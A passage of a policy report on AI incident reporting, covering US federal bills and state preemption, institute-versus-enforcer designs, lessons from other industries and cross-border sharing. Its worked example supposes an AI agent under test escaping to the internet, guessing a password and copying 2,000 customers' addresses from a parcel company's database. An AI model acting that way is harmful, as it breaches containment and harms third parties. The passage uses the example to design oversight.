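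On either reading, California would struggle to broaden its definition of a critical safety incident, as state officials have been asked to consider. The subject on which states could not legislate is also wider than the federal reporting duty. It includes reports of a "material failure of a safety mitigation", which the sponsors removed after June from the list of events that trigger the federal duty, and it covers developers of any AI model, not only the largest. Congress would therefore bar states from asking for some reports that federal officials would not receive either.

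For a recipient of incident reports, the most important objection to the FRONTIER Act is that its limits on states would apply even if the federal duties ended. The limits would begin when the act became law, up to 180 days before the federal reporting channel had to open, and would have no end date. If Congress never funded the under secretary's office, or later repealed the reporting duty but not the limits, states still couldn't fill the gap with new rules.

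The June draft was safer in this respect. Its override, its reporting duty and CAISI's statutory basis would all end after three years, and Congress could renew the override alone only by voting to do so. The time limit was a concession of sorts, since Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the idea had already brought Trahan considerable criticism. But if the reporting system took a year to set up, that would leave only two years to look for patterns before it expired.

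### The precedent of the 2022 cyber-incident law

Critics of a quick federal takeover often cite the 2022 statute on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Congress gave CISA 24 months to propose a rule and another 18 to finish it. CISA proposed one in April 2024 but hasn't finished it. Until it does, no company has to report under the statute, because Congress left CISA to define in the rule which companies are covered and which incidents they must report.

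The AI bills allow 180 days for their main rules, about a seventh of the time that CISA had. The shorter deadline may be less risky than it sounds, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in many industries, from hospitals to chemical plants. The FRONTIER Act and the June draft also define an incident in the bill itself, so a company would only need somewhere to send a report about stolen weights.

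The comparison still applies to "loss of control". The June draft gave the secretary broad authority to write regulations, which could probably have clarified the phrase. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary a shorter list of subjects for rules, which doesn't include defining an incident. In *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), Trahan's office calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". The under secretary could publish guidance, but a developer facing a large penalty could argue in court that the guidance went too far. The under secretary could also raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, even if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power.

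Moran's bill is the most exposed to a delay like CISA's. Developers wouldn't have to report anything until the secretary decided which models to cover, and companies would have strong reasons to dispute that list. But a delay would do much less damage than it would if Congress had already blocked the state laws, because those laws would remain in force in the meantime.

### Where the bills stand

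DLA Piper described the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft that had not yet been introduced. Many observers expected it to fail in committee or on the House floor, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The sponsors then advanced its frontier safety provisions separately. Obernolte's office presented the FRONTIER Act as part of the broader framework.

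On 23 July, the House referred the FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space and Technology. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce. H.R. 9363, the bill on CAISI's statutory basis, is further along, since the Science Committee approved it in June. But Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by 17 September the House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills its committees had approved over the summer.

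The White House is another obstacle. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described it in June as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. The White House's task force has since called incident reporting mandatory, which may make a statutory duty to report easier to accept, but not necessarily the audits and emergency orders also in the FRONTIER Act.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois reporting laws take effect. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

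## How could the work be divided between an institute and an enforcer?

An institute and an enforcer could divide the work in at least four ways. The institute alone could receive every report, the enforcer could receive them and ask the institute for advice, one desk could pass every report to both, or each could receive a different kind of report. Sending reports of serious harm to the enforcer and reports of near misses to the institute is closest to what is done in aviation, but it is also the slowest way to alert the enforcer when an incident turns out to be worse than it first looked.

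### How older industries do it

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system down into seven choices:

- *Policy goal*: learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable for them.
- *Actors*: who sends the reports and who receives them.
- *Type of incident*: harm to safety, violations of rights, or breaches of security.
- *Level of risk*: whether people report a dangerous feature of a system, the use of that system where it could do harm, a near miss, or actual harm.
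- *Enforcement*: whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory.
- *Anonymity*: whether everyone who sees a report knows who sent it, or only a few trusted people, or nobody.
- *Follow-up*: whether the recipient shares the report, publishes it, investigates, or takes action against someone.

Whether an incident report can lead to regulatory action depends largely on the reporting system's policy goal. Wei and Heim classified 28 reporting systems in seven American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams and rail. They also studied workplace safety and healthcare, but left them out of the classification because individual employers and hospitals do much of the reporting there. A report can directly result in regulatory action in 12 of the 13 systems meant for accountability, but in only two of the 15 meant for learning.

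| Who reports | Recipient | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant operators | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a regulator | Publication, regulatory action |
| Medical device manufacturers | Food and Drug Administration, a regulator | Publication, investigation, regulatory action |
| Members of the public, about pesticides | California's environmental regulator | Sharing, investigation, regulatory action |
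| Airlines, after accidents | National Transportation Safety Board, not a regulator | Publication, investigation |
| Aviation employees | NASA, not a regulator of airlines | Publication |
| Rail employees | NASA, not a regulator of railways | Publication |

Regulators usually receive the reports that companies must make by law, while other agencies tend to run reporting systems that don't punish anyone. Those agencies may also be keener to hear bad news, because a regulator that overlooked a danger has some reason not to collect evidence of it.

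Some evidence suggests that both kinds of system can work. Wei and Heim cite a study in which identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average where companies had to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. The study also shows how much the legal definition matters. In states that exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies didn't report a breach even when the thief had also taken the encryption key.

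Learning depends on near misses, which are much more common than harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

A trusted recipient doesn't guarantee that companies will take part. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined NASA's rail reporting system, which is modelled on its aviation one, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI, where competition discourages openness and there are almost no unions to help run a scheme. An AI institute would have far fewer companies to persuade, but a refusal by even one frontier developer would leave the institute without reports from a large part of the industry.

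### A confidential hub at NIST

*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a January 2025 memo by Robusto for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a voluntary federal hub for AI incident reports. Developers, whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed by AI could report incidents involving anything from discrimination to weapons, as well as hazards that might plausibly lead to an incident. The form would require very little information but accept as much as possible, and reporters could choose to reveal their names only to the hub's staff.

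Robusto wanted Congress to create the hub by statute, so that its promises of confidentiality would have legal force. Existing databases can't make such promises, and Robusto says they mostly store incidents that the media have already covered. NIST would run the hub because it has expertise in AI, isn't a regulator, and already runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. Employees who reported credible dangers would have legal protection against retaliation.

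The hub would probably suit the law firm's near miss well. But Robusto doesn't explain when, if ever, the hub would pass a report to an agency that can act on it. A rule for when to do that would be the most important one for a report about a care home without water.

### Four arrangements

The four arrangements below differ in who opens a report first and who else sees it.

- **Institute alone.** The institute receives every report in confidence and has no legal powers, as now. Robusto's hub is close to this.
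- **Enforcer with adviser.** Developers report by law to an agency that can demand records, order fixes and impose fines. The institute helps it to understand the reports.
- **Single intake.** One desk receives every report and passes it to both the enforcer and the institute. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does something similar for other emergencies. Wei and Heim describe how it sends reports of ecological damage to the environmental regulator and reports of train accidents to the railway regulator.
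- **Separate channels.** Developers must report serious harm to the enforcer, and can report near misses to the institute in confidence. Aviation works in a similar way.

### One incident under each arrangement

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased agent internally. At noon on a Monday, the agent gets onto the internet, guesses a password and enters a parcel company's customer database. The developer notices at noon on Wednesday and stops the test. At first the agent seems to have looked at one page and left. On Sunday, engineers reading the logs find that it copied 2,000 customers' addresses to a file-sharing site.

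To compare the arrangements fairly, we can assume that the developer behaves the same way in each. Within 24 hours of noticing the incident, it sends the government a two-page notice and tells the parcel company, which changes the password. It adds important findings later but shares its logs only if it has to. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting like this for severe incidents because it alerts the government early and gives the developer time to investigate.

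In this example, the law counts the copied addresses as serious harm, but not a login that does no damage. Current American law is narrower. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that California officials said even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold.

The times in the table are counted from noon on Wednesday. They match deadlines in existing laws and bills: 24 hours for emergencies in the three states, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, seven days in Moran's bill, and 15 days in California.

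| Time | Arrangement | Which officials know | Who can act | What officials may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Institute alone | Institute | Institute can test the model and give advice | A warning without names |
| | Enforcer with adviser | Enforcer, and the institute if asked | Enforcer can demand logs and keep the test stopped | Nothing, unless others are in danger |
| | Single intake | Both | Enforcer can demand logs; institute can test the model | A warning without names |
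| | Separate channels | Institute | Institute can test the model and give advice | A warning without names |
| 72 hours | Institute alone | Institute | Institute has test results but no logs | Advice on the weakness, without names |
| | Enforcer with adviser | Both | Enforcer has demanded the logs; institute helps to read them | A warning, if the enforcer agrees |
| | Single intake | Both | Enforcer has demanded the logs; institute also has test results | Advice on the weakness, without names |
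| | Separate channels | Institute | Institute has test results but no logs | Advice on the weakness, without names |
| 7 days | Institute alone | Institute, which relies on the developer for news of the copied addresses | Institute can urge the developer to get the file removed | Updated advice, without names |
| | Enforcer with adviser | Both | Enforcer can order the developer to act and open a case | That a case is open |
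| | Single intake | Both | Enforcer can order the developer to act and open a case | That a case is open; updated advice |
| | Separate channels | Both, after a second report | Enforcer can now demand the logs and open a case | That a case is open; updated advice |
| 15 days | Institute alone | Institute | Institute can recommend a fix; the developer decides when to resume | Technical findings, without names |
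| | Enforcer with adviser | Both | Enforcer can order a fix and seek a fine | The order; technical findings may have to wait |
| | Single intake | Both | Enforcer can order a fix and seek a fine | The order; technical findings, if the enforcer agrees |
| | Separate channels | Both | Enforcer can order a fix and seek a fine, using its own evidence | The order; technical findings from the confidential report, without names |

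The most urgent step, changing the password, happens on Thursday under every arrangement because the developer has told the victim. The parcel company can also publish what it knows at any time. None of the arrangements shortens the two days it took the developer to notice.

With separate channels, the enforcer may hear about the incident up to six days later than if it received the first report directly. On Thursday, the login looks like a near miss, so the developer tells only the institute. On Sunday, the engineers find the copied addresses, and the duty to tell the enforcer begins. If the deadline is 72 hours, the report can arrive as late as Wednesday. A 24-hour deadline would cut the maximum delay to four days.

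If the institute is the only recipient, a less honest developer could leave the copied addresses out of its updates. Without the logs, the institute could rely only on its own tests, which can't show what the agent did that Monday.

Suppose instead that the agent guesses the wrong password and gives up. Only the developer knows, and the law doesn't require a report. As with the law firm's near miss, the developer is more likely to tell an institute that promises confidentiality than to tell an enforcer or an intake desk that forwards every report to an enforcer. If near misses are anywhere near as common in AI as in hospitals, most of the useful evidence will come from cases like this one, and only the arrangements with a confidential channel are likely to collect much of it.

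A single intake desk could get some of both advantages if it kept near misses from the enforcer. Developers would send every report to the desk, which would forward reports of serious harm to both bodies and reports of near misses only to the institute. Developers would have to trust the desk to keep the two kinds of report separate.

### The rules each arrangement needs

#### Passing on confidential reports

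Developers need to know in advance when the recipient of a confidential report may share it with somebody else. An institute that is the sole recipient could share reports only when people are in danger or the developer agrees. An intake desk should state on its form who will read the report.

Separate channels require a rule for how the enforcer learns about the engineers' discovery on Sunday. The developer could be responsible for reporting it to the enforcer, and the institute could alert the enforcer only if the developer missed the deadline. The enforcer would not be allowed to use the confidential report as evidence, but it could demand the same logs from the developer. This protection probably encourages reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. GovAI recommends pilot schemes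 that protect companies that report early and candidly.

If the institute advises an enforcer, its evaluators may have tested the same model months earlier under a voluntary agreement. If they had to give those results to the enforcer, developers might stop giving the institute access to their models. The institute could use what it knows to explain the logs, and leave the enforcer to demand earlier test results from the developer.

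#### Deciding what is urgent

The first person to open a report may be a lawyer or a clerk who doesn't see why a brief login matters. A short list of criteria for urgency would help. A report could automatically be urgent if the agent is still running, the victim hasn't been told, someone may have taken the model's weights, or customers are using the same model. An enforcer would also need one of the institute's specialists on call. If the two bodies share a single intake, either could raise a report's urgency, but both would have to agree to lower it.

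If the institute and the enforcer have separate reporting channels, the developer chooses where to send a report. It could call a serious incident a near miss to avoid reporting it to the enforcer. Carmakers have exploited unclear rules in a similar way. Wei and Heim describe how some told the American road safety regulator that defects did not exist, and how one later recalled cars for the defects it had denied. The institute should therefore check within a day whether a report was sent to the right body.

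#### Avoiding duplicates

Without a common system for reporting cybersecurity incidents, 22 American federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements by 2023, some of which overlapped. AI incident reporting could become similarly fragmented. Hoefer notes that the October 2026 guidance sets up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. The White House's task force has also asked Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a process for companies to report incidents.

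One form and one case number, accepted by every recipient, would avoid most duplicates. With separate channels, the developer would use the same number in its second report. Staff should link reports from different people instead of deleting the extra ones, since the parcel company knows what its database contained and the developer knows what the agent was trying to do. Linking them can be difficult if the victim doesn't realise that an AI agent was involved, as in the RubyGems attack. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing agents to whoever runs them.

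#### Reports about the institute itself

AISI's failed test in July shows that an institute can cause an incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and resumed most of its testing by 1 October. The NCSC was helping to fix the controls, which is different from receiving a report and judging who was at fault.

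If the institute is the sole recipient, the law should name another body to receive reports about the institute itself, such as the NCSC in Britain or the Commerce Department's inspector general in the United States. If there is an enforcer, it can receive these reports, but it would need a different technical adviser for them. An intake desk would leave the institute off the list of recipients. With separate channels, the institute's near misses would also have to go elsewhere, because it can't usefully report to itself in confidence. An enforcer that tests models, as the EU AI Office now can, also needs another body to receive reports about its own incidents.

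### Sharing reports across borders

If the parcel company is in Singapore and the developer is in California, an American recipient also needs a contact abroad. The institutes have an international network, but it works on how to test models and has not announced a system for sharing incident reports.

The founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes considered incidents before it began work in November 2024. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the EU supported, listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among possible joint steps. But the four priorities in the network's mission statement (2024) were research, testing, guidance and inclusion, not incidents.

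The network has concentrated further on testing since then. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice guide in July and would next look closely at the testing of agents.

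That work would help with incidents indirectly, because institutes that test agents in similar ways can more easily check each other's findings. But the institutes may have different aims. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. CAISI might hesitate to tell the nine other members that an American model had failed.

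In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a voluntary pilot in which countries would share reports of serious AI failures and near misses. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) says participants would first agree on categories of incident and what to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports. Governments, businesses and other users of AI would supply the reports, so there would be an account from the parcel company as well as the developer. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised expert talks but set no date and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

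The same month, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which calls for an international body to record failures to contain AI models. Reporting to it would be mandatory, and the reports would eventually become public. This would give researchers much more to learn from than Wong's pilot would, but developers would have less reason to volunteer embarrassing details.

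China is outside the institutes' network, so the United States has approached it separately. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the presidents' summit that week ended without a formal AI agreement.

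The institutes could adapt a model from nuclear power, in which countries collect their own reports and pass on to the International Atomic Energy Agency only what others can learn from. In the parcel company's case, CAISI could immediately send Singapore's institute a warning that names the victim, and later send all the members a technical account without names.

The agency generally requires a country to have a national reporting system before it can join the international one. The AI network would probably have to relax that rule at first, because Zeng and colleagues found few countries with stable arrangements for reporting incidents. They also list cross-border exchange of risk information among the most evident gaps.

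Sharing confidential reports across the network is also a problem because one member, the EU, can fine developers. If CAISI shared a developer's confidential report of a near miss with every member, it could reach the EU AI Office. The members would need to agree that nobody may use a shared report for enforcement or pass it on without the sender's consent. The AI Office would find this hard to promise because it is an enforcer. Until it can, CAISI could send it only the technical account, but there are so few frontier developers that the office might still guess whose model it was.
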